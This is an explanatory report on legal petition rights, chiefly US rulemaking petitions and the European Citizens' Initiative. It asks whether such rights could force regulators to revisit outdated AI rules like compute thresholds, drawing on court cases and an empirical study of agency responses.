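# Petition rights and the reconsideration of AI rules

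## What is a petition right, and what could it do for AI rules?

A petition right is a legal entitlement to ask a public body to make, change or repeal a rule, and to receive an answer. Petitioning is much older than the entitlement to an answer. The American colonists complained in the Declaration of Independence that Britain had answered their petitions only with "repeated injury", and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects petitioning without obliging the government to reply. *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2020), a guide by the US Congressional Research Service, quotes a legal scholar who described the constitutional right as "little more than the right to make a clamor".

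Modern petition rights also require officials to answer. Two well-documented examples are the petition for rulemaking, which US federal agencies have had to accept since 1946, and the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), through which a million EU citizens can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. Neither is specific to AI, but a similar right might help there, because rules on AI go out of date quickly and the officials in charge may not notice.

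### How AI rules go out of date

Lawmakers who write rules for AI have to settle definitions, numerical thresholds and lists of risky uses in advance. The EU's AI Act bans a list of practices outright, and eight of them became illegal in February 2025. That list did not include "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. According to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, lawmakers had to amend the Act to add them, through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The ban on these apps took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). This was twenty-two months after the first eight bans, although the harm was already known.

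The same package delayed some of the Act's other requirements, as public policy professor Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026). Reopening a law gives people a chance to weaken it as well as strengthen it.

Thresholds also become outdated, but less visibly. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs to train it. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 10²⁵ is ten trillion trillion of them.) Developers above the threshold must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, which President Trump has since revoked. As *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, both thresholds count only the computation used in training and leave out inference, the computation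 a model uses each time it answers. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold. Developers can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model they already have, or use unusually large amounts of computation at inference.

Computing power is only a proxy for what a system can do, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) stresses, although regulators use it more often than direct measures of capability. A model trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests. So a capability jump (a sudden rise in what models can do, large enough to make a rule's assumptions wrong) can happen without any change in the number that triggers the rule.

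The AI Act allows updates to the threshold under Article 51(3) but contains no formula for them, so somebody has to notice when an update is needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a proposal to raise the figure to 10²⁶ and add periodic review. It also finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check whether developers report their training computation accurately. Officials therefore depend on what companies tell them and on their own decision to review the threshold.

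Some legal scholars think petitions suit this kind of problem. Bull (2015), in *Building a Framework for Governance*, proposes using them more widely to overcome what he calls regulatory inertia. Savitz, in *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight*, argues that a petition is an individual's only way to challenge an agency rule that changing facts have made obsolete.

### The two instruments

The US right to petition for a rule is set out in one sentence of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules. Section 553(e) of title 5 of the US Code, as reproduced on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, requires every agency to give anyone with an interest in the matter "the right to petition for the issuance, amendment, or repeal of a rule". Section 555 requires agencies to answer. They must conclude a matter presented to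 them "within a reasonable time" (section 555(b)) and give prompt notice of a denial, with a brief statement of the grounds unless the denial explains itself or repeats an earlier one (section 555(e)).

An agency must consider a petition and answer it, but it need not do what the petitioner asks. If it refuses, the petitioner can ask a court to review the refusal. The right covers binding regulations and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, guidance documents, such as an agency's statement of how it reads a law. A petition cannot give an agency a power over AI that Congress has not delegated.

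The ECI rests on Article 11(4) of the Treaty on European Union. The Brussels Times' *European Citizens’ Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices* (2026) sets out the steps. At least seven EU citizens living in seven different member countries register a proposal, and the Commission checks that the proposal falls within the Commission's powers. The organisers then have one year to collect a million signatures. If they succeed, the Commission must reply formally within six months. It does not have to propose a law, and any law it does propose still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

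One person can file an APA petition, and the agency judges it on the request and the reasons for it. An ECI needs a campaign across several EU countries before the Commission has to reply on the substance. A US petitioner asks an agency to use powers it already has, while ECI organisers ask for new legislation, which may amend or replace an existing law.

Either of them is easy to confuse with more familiar ways of complaining. An online petition on a campaign website can gather many signatures, but they usually have no legal effect. The ECI looks similar, but the Commission must reply once the organisers have enough signatures.

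Public comments have legal standing in the United States, but the agency chooses the subject and when people can comment. It publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from anyone for a set period, and then considers whether to change the proposal. Savitz notes that the issues raised in the comments matter, not how many people take one side. A petitioner chooses both the subject and the timing, which someone needs if the technology has changed since the agency wrote the rule.

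A complaint about one company differs from a petition because it asks an authority to enforce an existing rule. In 2025, a person whose photograph had been run through a nudification app might have complained to the police or the platform, but that complaint could not have added nudification to the AI Act's list of banned practices.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In police patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to catch and deter violations of its goals. In fire alarm oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect agency decisions, accuse agencies of violating its goals and seek a remedy. It then waits for someone to complain.

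The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives an example of each kind of oversight. The yearly budget hearings, where committees question agency heads, are a patrol. The alarm example is from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress investigated and passed legislation.

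*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes a fire alarm as a reliable notice of bad performance that takes the boss little or no effort to get. This makes alarms attractive, whereas patrols take staff time and cover only a sample. For AI rules, a periodic review of the compute threshold would be a patrol. A researcher would raise an alarm by showing the Commission that a model under the threshold could do what models above it do.

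A petition for rulemaking is similar to the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, in which complaints can end up in Congress, but Congress is free to ignore those complaints. A petition goes to the agency responsible for the rule, which must by law respond. The drawback is that officials judge criticism of their own work, which is one reason court review matters.

The duty also changes who bears the cost of a false alarm. Cameron and Gordon discuss research by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec on appeal judges who dissent partly to attract the Supreme Court's attention. A judge with extreme views may do so too often, and the Supreme Court may then stop listening, a "boy who cried wolf" problem. A regulator with a legal duty to answer cannot simply stop listening. That protects an unpopular petitioner who happens to be right. It also means that weak petitions use up staff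 time that could have gone to other rules, a cost that the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Petitions for Rulemaking* (2014) acknowledges. (The Conference is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.)

### What "forcing reconsideration" can mean

Campaigners who say they want to force a regulator to reconsider a rule may mean any of four very different results.

The weakest is an acknowledgement, in which the agency confirms that it has the petition and, ideally, reports its status. Agencies do not always provide even this. Some petitioners told researchers working for the Administrative Conference that they had trouble finding out the status of petitions they had filed.

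A reasoned answer, in which the agency says yes or no and explains why, is more useful. The APA requires only a brief statement, and the Conference found that many explanations had little substance. It recommended that agencies give real reasons instead of automatically citing tight budgets or competing priorities.

When an agency reopens a rule, it formally starts the process of making, changing or repealing it. US lawyers call the decision to do this a grant. The agency still cannot skip any steps. It must publish a proposal and take comments where the law requires them, and it may end up keeping the existing rule. Savitz likewise says that a petitioner's win in court begins a new proceeding, which the agency still controls.

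The strongest result a petition can have is a changed rule, and some petitions achieve it. Walters (2019), in *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda*, describes how a group of electric utilities petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency in May 2017 to revisit its 2015 rule on storing coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power stations. The agency granted the petition in four months. It proposed a looser rule in March 2018 and finalized it that July, a result environmental groups called a betrayal.

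Reconsideration, in the strict sense, means that officials look afresh at whether a rule should stand. Acknowledging a petition is not enough, and a reasoned answer counts only if officials have examined the merits. The rule need not change, since a regulator can examine a threshold carefully and rightly keep it.

The general US petition right guarantees only an answer. A petition trigger would go further by requiring a regulator to reconsider a rule by a set date if it receives a valid petition. The Endangered Species Act comes close to this. Where practicable, officials must decide within 90 days whether a petition to list or delist a species presents substantial information. If it does, they must promptly begin reviewing the species.

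### Four tests

Whether a petition right would help with AI rules depends on how such rights work in practice, which can be judged by four tests: uptake, responsiveness, capture and new information.

A petition right can reveal harms only if people use it, and what counts is use by outsiders, meaning anyone who is neither the regulator nor a company subject to the rule, such as a researcher, a campaign group or a person harmed by an AI system. The evidence from the United States is mixed at best. The Congressional Research Service calls the right to petition under the Administrative Procedure Act "arguably underused", and the Administrative Conference found that most petitions come from "sophisticated stakeholders" rather than other members of the public. Still, companies that already meet officials regularly have other ways to make their views known, so a petition could be most useful to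 people without that access.

Responsiveness is how often and how fast officials answer petitions, and how often they agree. Any official decision to grant or refuse a petition is a response. Refusals count because a good one can show that a rule still works. Speed matters more for AI than for most subjects. The Administrative Conference suggested that agencies set themselves a deadline, such as 6, 12 or 18 months. Even 18 months is less time than it took to add nudification to the AI Act's list, but it is long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced.

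Another problem is capture, a lasting tilt of regulation towards one interest, usually the regulated industry, at the public's expense. Walters separates two forms, borrowing from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Corrosive capture happens when firms get rules weakened, and the coal ash petition shows how they might do this. Anti-competitive capture happens when firms obtain new rules that mostly burden their rivals. A large AI developer could, for instance, petition on safety grounds for testing requirements that only a large developer can afford. Outsiders have biases too. Cameron and Gordon describe students who protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low and keep quiet when the mark is too high. Similarly, a regulator that hears only from people with a grievance will learn only about errors that hurt them.

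The case for a right to petition over AI rules depends most on whether petitions give regulators information they lack. A right that is good at putting pressure on officials who ignore a threshold they know is obsolete may be poor at bringing evidence to officials who don't know. Walters offers some encouragement, since the agencies in his study tended to use petitions to adjust existing rules to changed circumstances or new technologies, which is roughly what an ageing compute threshold needs. He also concluded that petitions are rarely transformative, which is less encouraging for anyone who wants the rules to cover a wholly new kind of harm. A researcher could give Commission staff new information by documenting a way around the threshold that they had never seen, whereas a campaign that only added signatures to a familiar complaint would not, even if the complaint were justified.

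## What can a petitioner force a US agency to do?

The APA guarantees a petitioner an answer, so the strength of the right depends on what judges will do when an agency answers badly or not at all. The agency controls almost every step until the dispute reaches court.

### Filing and docketing

The APA sets no form, fee or standard of evidence for a petition and requires only that the petitioner be an "interested person". In a 1947 manual on the new statute, the Attorney General told agencies they could limit the right to people whom the rule affects or would affect. Agencies otherwise write their own filing rules, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Food and Drug Administration requires certain petitioners to sign the petition, send four copies and include the information they refer to. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, asks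 for little more than the text of the proposed rule or the name of the rule to repeal.

Many agencies then open a docket, a numbered public file, though the APA does not require one. Some also publish a notice and invite comments on the petition. The insurer Thrivent petitioned the SEC in December 2021 (*Thrivent Financial for Lutherans v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, FindLaw). The SEC docketed the petition the next month and had met with the company three times by August 2023, but had not decided on the petition.

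A Senate committee report on the bill that became the APA said that agencies must "fully and promptly" consider petitions. But the APA itself does not require agencies to report progress or ask for missing evidence, so a petitioner has nothing to enforce until the agency refuses the petition or stays silent for too long.

### When the agency does not answer

Section 706(1) of the APA allows a court to compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". The petitioner usually asks an appeals court for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to perform a legal duty, but judges rarely grant one.

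Most courts judge delay by a test from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC. Consumer groups had complained that the telephone company AT&T overcharged its customers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had left the matter undecided for years. The judges did not order a decision, because the FCC had promised one, but they kept the case open and made the agency report its progress. They also set out six considerations:

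- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- If Congress has set a timetable, or shown how fast it expects the agency to move, that helps to define what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- The court should consider how a faster decision would affect the agency's other work, especially work of higher priority.
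- The court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- The court can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency acted improperly.

The test for unreasonable delay sets no fixed deadline, and the agency's other work can outweigh all the other factors. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration had missed a 180-day statutory deadline for deciding on generic drugs. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies, still refused to order a faster decision because that would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue. In *In re American Rivers* (2004), the same court held that a reasonable time is normally a matter of weeks or months. It gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission 45 days to answer a petition about dams on the Snake River, which had been pending for more than six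 years.

Eleven months after petitioning the SEC, Thrivent asked the D.C. Circuit to order an answer and lost. It asked again in October 2024, and the SEC refused its petition in March 2025, while that request was still pending. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency trading platform, sued about nine months after petitioning the SEC. According to Judge Ambro (2025), in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the appeals court asked the SEC only for a progress report, and the SEC refused the petition about two months after delivering the report. A lawsuit may speed up an answer even if the court never orders one, although Coinbase and Thrivent cannot prove that theirs did.

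### The chlorpyrifos petition

A court that finds unreasonable delay can order an answer, but the agency can still answer no. This happened with chlorpyrifos, an insecticide used on many food crops. In September 2007, the Pesticide Action Network North America and the Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revoke all its chlorpyrifos "tolerances", the legal limits on residue in food. They cited evidence that exposure before birth harms children's brain development. They filed under the federal food statute, which has its own petition procedure and lets the EPA keep a tolerance only if it is safe.

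The EPA missed its own target dates for answering. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, declined to intervene because the agency had promised a final answer by February 2014. The EPA missed that date too, and in August 2015 the court called the delay "egregious" and gave the agency until the end of October to act.

The EPA responded by proposing to revoke every tolerance, and the court set a deadline, eventually March 2017, for a final decision. Scott Pruitt, the EPA administrator under the new president, Donald Trump, refused the petition two days before the deadline, saying the science was unsettled. The refusal complied with the court's order, which required only a final decision.

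The groups filed formal objections with the EPA and went back to court. In August 2018 a Ninth Circuit panel overturned the refusal and told the EPA to revoke all the tolerances within 60 days. The court then set that ruling aside so a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. In April 2019 those judges ordered only that the EPA decide the objections within 90 days, and the EPA rejected them that July. The groups sued again. In *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (April 2021), the Ninth Circuit held two to one that the EPA could not keep tolerances it had not found safe. The agency had to revoke them, or change them and publish a finding that the new limits were safe. The EPA, by then under President Biden, revoked them all that August.

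Growers challenged the revocation in another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, and won in November 2023. EPA staff had earlier identified eleven crops on which farmers might safely keep using chlorpyrifos if they stopped using it on others, and the judges held that the agency had wrongly disregarded this option. The old limits took effect again. In December 2024, seventeen years after the petition, the EPA proposed to revoke all the limits except those for the eleven crops.

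The environmental groups had unusual advantages. The food statute specified what the EPA had to do about an unsafe tolerance, and the danger was to children's health, which counts heavily under TRAC. Few petitioners who rely on the APA alone could expect a court to go as far as the Ninth Circuit did in 2021.

### When the agency refuses

A refusal is a final decision that a court can review. The court asks whether it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", the APA's usual standard, but applies that standard far more leniently than when an agency makes or repeals a rule. Ambro gives the example of a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because the agency had not considered airbags properly. Ambro thought the agency would probably have won if it had merely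 refused a petition for such a rule.

Judges defer to an agency's decision not to make a rule because it depends on budgets, staff and competing priorities, which courts are badly placed to assess. They intervene mainly when the agency has misread the law, when the facts behind an existing rule have fundamentally changed, or when the agency has not explained its decision.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best-known case of an agency misreading the law. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles under the Clean Air Act. The EPA refused in 2003. It argued that it lacked the power to do so, and that regulating would be unwise even if it could, because of, among other things, scientific uncertainty and the possible effect on climate negotiations with other countries.

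The Supreme Court held, five to four, that courts can review such refusals, though only very deferentially. It found that the EPA did have the power to regulate the gases, and that the agency's policy reasons were irrelevant because the Clean Air Act tied the decision to whether the gases endanger public health or welfare. The Court did not order the EPA to regulate, but required it to decide that question or give a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not.

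The EPA did not find that greenhouse gases endanger the public until December 2009, after President Obama had replaced President Bush, and it then set vehicle standards. The second Trump administration has since moved to undo the finding. The ruling forced the EPA to address the question Congress had set, but administrations have answered it differently. A petitioner has a weaker case when the statute merely allows the agency to act, because the agency can then give many more reasons for leaving a rule alone.

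Courts read the changed-facts ground narrowly, though it seems well suited to fast-moving technology. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), campaigners wanted stricter rules against soring, which includes fastening chains to a horse's front legs to change its gait. The Department of Agriculture had earlier allowed lighter devices because tests appeared to show they were harmless, and had said that a university study might lead it to change the rules. The study found evidence of harm from methods the department had not banned. The department refused the petition in a few sentences, and the D.C. Circuit told it to explain the refusal or start a new rulemaking.

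Coinbase made the same argument, claiming that securities rules assume firms can comply and that digital assets had made this untrue. Judge Ambro rejected the claim because the principle applies only when an agency explicitly based its decision on a fact that later changed, and the SEC had never stated the assumption Coinbase pointed to.

### Coinbase and Thrivent

Coinbase petitioned the SEC in July 2022 for rules on when digital assets count as securities and how firms that trade them could comply. It argued that existing disclosure rules suit companies with managers and accounts, whereas many digital assets have no central issuer that could register them. In June 2023, while the petition was still pending, the SEC sued Coinbase for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency.

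The SEC refused the petition in December 2023 and gave its reasons in one paragraph. It disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable, preferred to learn from projects already under way, and had other priorities. In January 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found all three reasons insufficiently explained. The SEC had not said why it thought the rules were workable. Its lawyers told the court that successful enforcement cases proved they were, but the judges would consider only the reasons in the refusal itself. The SEC had supported its claim about priorities only by pointing to the rest of its agenda.

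Ambro set a modest standard. Any one of the SEC's three reasons would have been enough if the agency had explained it, and the agency did not have to answer every point in the petition. He contrasted the SEC's refusal with an earlier one by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). When asked to regulate metalworking fluids, OSHA had named three more urgent hazards and explained why they came first, and a court upheld its refusal.

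Coinbase also asked the court to order a rulemaking, and the judges refused. They cited *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002), about the carcinogen hexavalent chromium, as a model for such an order. OSHA had begun work on a stricter limit in 1993 and said nine years later that it might need another ten or twenty years. Its own assessment predicted between 88 and 342 extra cancer deaths for every thousand workers exposed over a working lifetime. Coinbase's interests, by contrast, were mainly economic. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025) still judged the ruling a win on balance, because the SEC now had to explain why it had refused Coinbase's petition.

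Most of what Coinbase wanted came from the change of government a week after the ruling. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and the SEC announced a Crypto Task Force the next day. The two commissioners then in office had both dissented from the 2023 refusal, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase says full dismissal of SEC lawsuit is imminent*. The SEC dropped its enforcement case on 27 February. In a press release quoted in Seward & Kissel's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field*, it cited the task force's pending work as the reason and said the decision did not reflect a view on the merits of the case.

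The SEC then issued a joint release with the CFTC, which regulates commodity futures, interpreting how securities law applies to crypto assets, effective in March 2026 (SEC and CFTC 2026). On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed its first rules written specifically for sales of crypto assets. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) traces the proposal largely to letters sent to the task force. The rules would exempt some offerings from registration but would not settle what trading platforms such as Coinbase must do to register. Four years after Coinbase petitioned, its regulator was friendlier, a lawsuit against it had ended, and the SEC had proposed rules covering part of its request.

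Thrivent wanted to settle disputes with all its customers through its own arbitration programme. The rules of FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulatory body, prevent this for customers who hold investment products. Thrivent petitioned the SEC, which can change FINRA's rules, and argued that they conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act. In March 2025, after more than three years, the SEC denied the petition in a three-paragraph letter. It said that arbitration was not on its agenda and that its staff were busy with other matters. It did not discuss whether the rules were lawful.

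The D.C. Circuit sent the petition back to the SEC on 21 July 2026. Judge Millett called the SEC's explanation "a truism, not a reason", because it would have fitted any petition. She contrasted it with the EPA's refusal to regulate air pollution from coal mines, which the court had upheld in 2014. The EPA had also cited limited resources, but it had described its staff and budget, listed the court-ordered rules it had to finish first, and explained that it was dealing with larger sources of emissions before mines.

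Thrivent argued that an agency must always grant a petition against an unlawful rule. The court rejected this because every petitioner who calls a rule unlawful believes that it is, so any of them could have their petition handled ahead of others. The court also declined to strike down the FINRA rules because the 60-day period for challenging their approval had long passed.

The SEC's new leadership did not give Thrivent what it wanted either, refusing the petition after the change of government. It may still do so. Millett noted that in September 2025 the SEC had taken a more favourable view of arbitration clauses between companies and their investors, and she expected it to reconsider the petition in good faith. The ruling came four years and seven months after Thrivent filed its petition, and gave it only the right to have the petition reconsidered.

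### Who may sue

Coinbase and Thrivent could easily show that the rules affected them because they had to follow those rules. A petitioner who doesn't have to follow a rule may be unable to show that it affects them, in which case a court will not review the agency's refusal.

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which Savitz describes as a three-part test. The person must have suffered a concrete and personal injury, or face one soon. The injury must be traceable to the defendant, and a court ruling must be likely to remedy it. Courts relax the test somewhat when an official has denied someone a procedural right. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, for example, the state did not have to prove that vehicle rules would stop the sea from rising. It had standing because it was losing coastline it owned, and the Court gave its position as a state special weight.

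Filing a petition does not by itself give the petitioner standing to sue if the agency refuses. In *Gettman v. DEA* (2002), a campaigner and a magazine had petitioned the Drug Enforcement Administration to loosen its classification of marijuana. The statute allowed them to petition, but the D.C. Circuit held that they also had to show a concrete injury to challenge the refusal in court.

Savitz argues that courts apply the wrong standing test when a petitioner challenges an agency's refusal. They treat the case like a challenge to a rule, which may affect millions of people, any of whom could sue. In her view, a refusal is a decision in a dispute between the agency and one petitioner. Only that petitioner can contest it, and only for abuse of discretion. She concludes that petitioners should have standing almost automatically, as parties to individual decisions normally do.

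US law already treats one kind of request in roughly this way. If an agency refuses someone a document under the Freedom of Information Act, that person can sue without explaining why they want it. But the Supreme Court held in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) that losing a procedural right is not enough to sue without some concrete interest at stake, which is a problem for Savitz. A court can order an agency to hand over a document the requester lacks, whereas a petitioner who wants a reasoned answer may gain nothing else from it. Savitz is right that a refusal differs from a rule, but a court would also have to accept that an unexplained refusal is an injury in its own right. For now, petitioners need to plan on proving some other harm.

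### A petition about a diffuse AI risk

Suppose a US agency has adopted a rule requiring safety tests for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A campaign group petitions the agency to lower the threshold, arguing that models below it could help someone make a biological weapon. The agency refuses.

The group would first struggle to show standing because the danger threatens everyone about equally and has not yet harmed anyone. In *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), the D.C. Circuit required people who sue over a future risk to show that the government's action substantially increases the risk and that the resulting chance of harm is substantial. Causation would also be hard to prove, because any harm would depend on the actions of a developer and then a criminal. Spending money on the campaign would not help, because the Supreme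 Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot gain standing simply by spending money to oppose the defendant's action.

A large membership can help a group establish standing if the risk to each member can be estimated. When the Natural Resources Defense Council sued over a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, the extra lifetime risk of skin cancer was roughly one in 200,000 or somewhat higher. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit accepted that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer as a result, and found that this was enough for standing. No comparable figure exists for an AI-assisted attack, so a group would do better to petition alongside someone an AI system has already harmed, such as a person whose photograph a nudification app has altered, or a state government with an interest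 like that of Massachusetts.

If the group got into court, the seriousness of the risk would start to help its case. Under TRAC, courts tolerate less delay when health is at stake. The D.C. Circuit also requires an agency to address a petition that reveals a plausible danger to life. In 2017, it applied that principle to a passengers' group's warning that shrinking airline seats could slow evacuations.

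Petitioners can also use evidence to make an agency explain its decision. In *Environmental Health Trust v. FCC* (2021), campaigners cited studies reporting harm from radio waves at levels below the official limits. The D.C. Circuit sent back the FCC's decision to keep the limits because the agency had not explained why it found those studies unpersuasive. A researcher with evidence that a model below the compute threshold could do something dangerous would have a similar claim to an explanation.

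That researcher would have an even stronger case if the agency had explained why it chose the number. If the agency had written that models below the threshold could not give useful help with weapons, a test showing otherwise would remove the basis for the rule, much as the university study threatened to do for the rules on horses. If the agency had published only the figure, it could reply, as the SEC did to Coinbase, that it had never relied on that assumption.

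US law guarantees a petitioner a reasoned answer, though it usually comes late. Coinbase waited seventeen months for a refusal and thirty months in all for a ruling that the refusal was inadequate. For Thrivent, the waits were thirty-nine and fifty-five months. After such a ruling, the agency can refuse again with better reasons, as the Federal Aviation Administration did in 2018 when it reconsidered the petition about airline seats.

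## Who petitions US agencies, and who gets what they ask for?

Coinbase and Thrivent took their regulator to court, which few petitioners do. Walters reports that the legal scholars Jason Schwartz and Richard Revesz found little litigation over petitions when they surveyed agencies and petitioners for the Administrative Conference in 2014. Some petitioners threaten to sue after a long wait, but often the agency then refuses the petition and the petitioner drops the case.

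Most petitions therefore begin and end inside an agency, where outsiders can see little. The Administrative Conference found in 2014 that few agencies had official procedures for accepting, processing and answering petitions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Walters made the most complete attempt to find out what happens to petitions, following every petition for rulemaking that three agencies received from 2000 through most of 2016.

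Earlier researchers mostly studied public comments on proposed rules, where businesses dominate. Walters cites Cary Coglianese's finding that individual companies commented on 96% of a sample of environmental rules from 1989 to 1991, and that business interests wrote almost 60% of the comments. By the time an agency proposes a rule, it has usually decided what the rule will do, so comments tend to change technical details. Petitions come earlier, when the agency is deciding whether to act at all. There can also be a record of petitions the agency denied or ignored, whereas a list of finished rules contains only the requests that succeeded.

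### How Walters classified 290 petitions

Walters chose the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which deals with dangerous household goods; the Food Safety and Inspection Service, which oversees meat and poultry; and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards. All three make many health and safety rules, and he could get their records. He searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for the agencies' replies, but some missing files required a trip to the Food Safety and Inspection Service's docket room in Washington. NHTSA received 160 of the petitions, the Food Safety and Inspection Service 90 and the Consumer Product Safety Commission 40.

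He read each petition, or the agency's description of it, and classified it in four ways:

- **Petitioner:** an individual, a single business, an industry association, or a public interest group, meaning any advocacy group without a business orientation.
- **Direction:** pro-regulatory if the petitioner wanted new or stronger requirements, deregulatory if the petitioner wanted to soften or remove them.
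- **Nature:** substantive if the request would probably have significant policy effects, technical if it fitted the way the programme already worked.
- **Scope:** original if the request needed a new section in the Code of Federal Regulations, derivative if it only amended existing text.

Walters also counted a petition as pro-regulatory if it asked for new wording to keep the existing level of control as technology changed. By that definition, a request to lower an AI compute threshold because smaller models had become more capable would count as pro-regulatory, even if it only restored the coverage lawmakers originally intended.

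Classifying petitions takes judgement, so a research assistant independently classified a random sample. The assistant's labels matched the original ones 87.5% of the time on the type of petitioner and 82.5% of the time on whether a petition was deregulatory. Two people choosing between two labels will often agree by chance, and after correcting for this, their agreement on whether a petition was deregulatory was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

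When the data ended, 115 petitions had received no answer. The agencies may have answered some later and quietly dropped others, and Walters could not tell which. These petitions matter a good deal for his results by type of petitioner.

### What each group asked for

Businesses filed 170 of the 290 petitions (58.6%), with 98 from single companies and 72 from industry associations. Public interest groups filed 78 and individuals filed 41. The one remaining non-business petition has no type in the breakdown.

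Few petitioners were individuals, but Walters thinks individuals play a larger part in petitioning than in later stages of rulemaking. Most of them raised consumer problems. Justine May, for example, owned a recreational vehicle whose tyres kept blowing out because its appliances and attachments exceeded the maximum load. The manufacturer told her that no regulation required it to report how much weight the vehicle could carry. She petitioned NHTSA in January 2000, and the agency eventually made a rule.

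Businesses tended to make narrower requests. About 83% of their petitions sought to amend existing text, 57% sought looser rules and nearly half were technical. In April 2007, an alliance of carmakers asked NHTSA to change how it handled a list of child seats that manufacturers had to use when testing airbags. NHTSA had not kept the list current as promised, and carmakers could not buy some of the seats because they were no longer in production. The alliance proposed letting manufacturers use any edition of the list for five model years after it took effect.

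Of the petitions from individuals and public interest groups, 85% asked for more regulation and 89% were substantive. More than half would have required a new section of the code.

Some businesses also wanted more regulation. The National Chicken Council asked for labelling rules on raw stuffed chicken products that look ready to eat, and General Motors asked NHTSA to require daytime running lamps on new vehicles. Firms on the Fortune 500 lists asked for more regulation in 13 of 25 petitions, compared with 29 of 72 for smaller firms. Walters suggests that the biggest companies may use petitions to raise barriers to their competitors, while smaller ones seek relief from regulation, although the numbers are too small to establish a motive.

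Petitioning declined over the period. The early peak, under President George W. Bush, came mostly from businesses that wanted to amend existing rules, while the number of petitions from individuals and public interest groups stayed fairly steady. Businesses may have expected a better hearing from a Republican administration, or Democratic administrations may make more rules unprompted and leave less for petitioners to ask for. Walters's data cannot separate the two explanations.

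### From 290 petitions to 40 rules

Of the 290 petitions, the agencies had answered 175, granted 63 (about 22%) and turned 40 (about 14%) into final rules by the time the data ended.

Most petitions failed before any rulemaking began. The agencies refused 112 and left 115 unanswered. When they granted a petition, they finished the rule nearly two-thirds of the time. That share probably rose later, because many of the grants were made in the last few years of the data.

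Half of the answered petitions got a response within 573 days (about nineteen months), and a quarter within 264 days. The slowest response took 3,805 days, more than ten years. The median is longer than the longest deadline the Administrative Conference suggested agencies set themselves, and it understates the usual wait because it excludes petitions still pending.

A final rule takes even longer. In December 2007, NHTSA published its rule on how much weight vehicles like May's can carry, almost eight years after she asked for it.

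### Results by petitioner

The table shows the results for each type of petitioner. The numbers of answers and grants are calculated from the percentages and sample sizes that Walters reports.

| Petitioner | Filed | Answered | Granted | Grants as share of answered | Grants as share of filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 41 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 15% |
| Public interest groups | 78 | 35 | 12 | 34% | 15% |
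| Single businesses | 98 | 68 | 23 | 34% | 23% |
| Industry associations | 72 | 42 | 22 | 52% | 31% |

Agencies answered individuals' petitions more often than anyone else's, but usually denied them. Walters gives the agencies some credit for replying to the least powerful petitioners, citing social psychology research suggesting that people care more about whether officials listen than about whether they get what they want. Petitioners benefit from being heard, but that does not change a rule.

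Agencies answered less than half of the petitions from public interest groups. Those they answered were as likely to succeed as petitions from a single company. Industry associations had the highest success rate, with more than half of their answered petitions granted.

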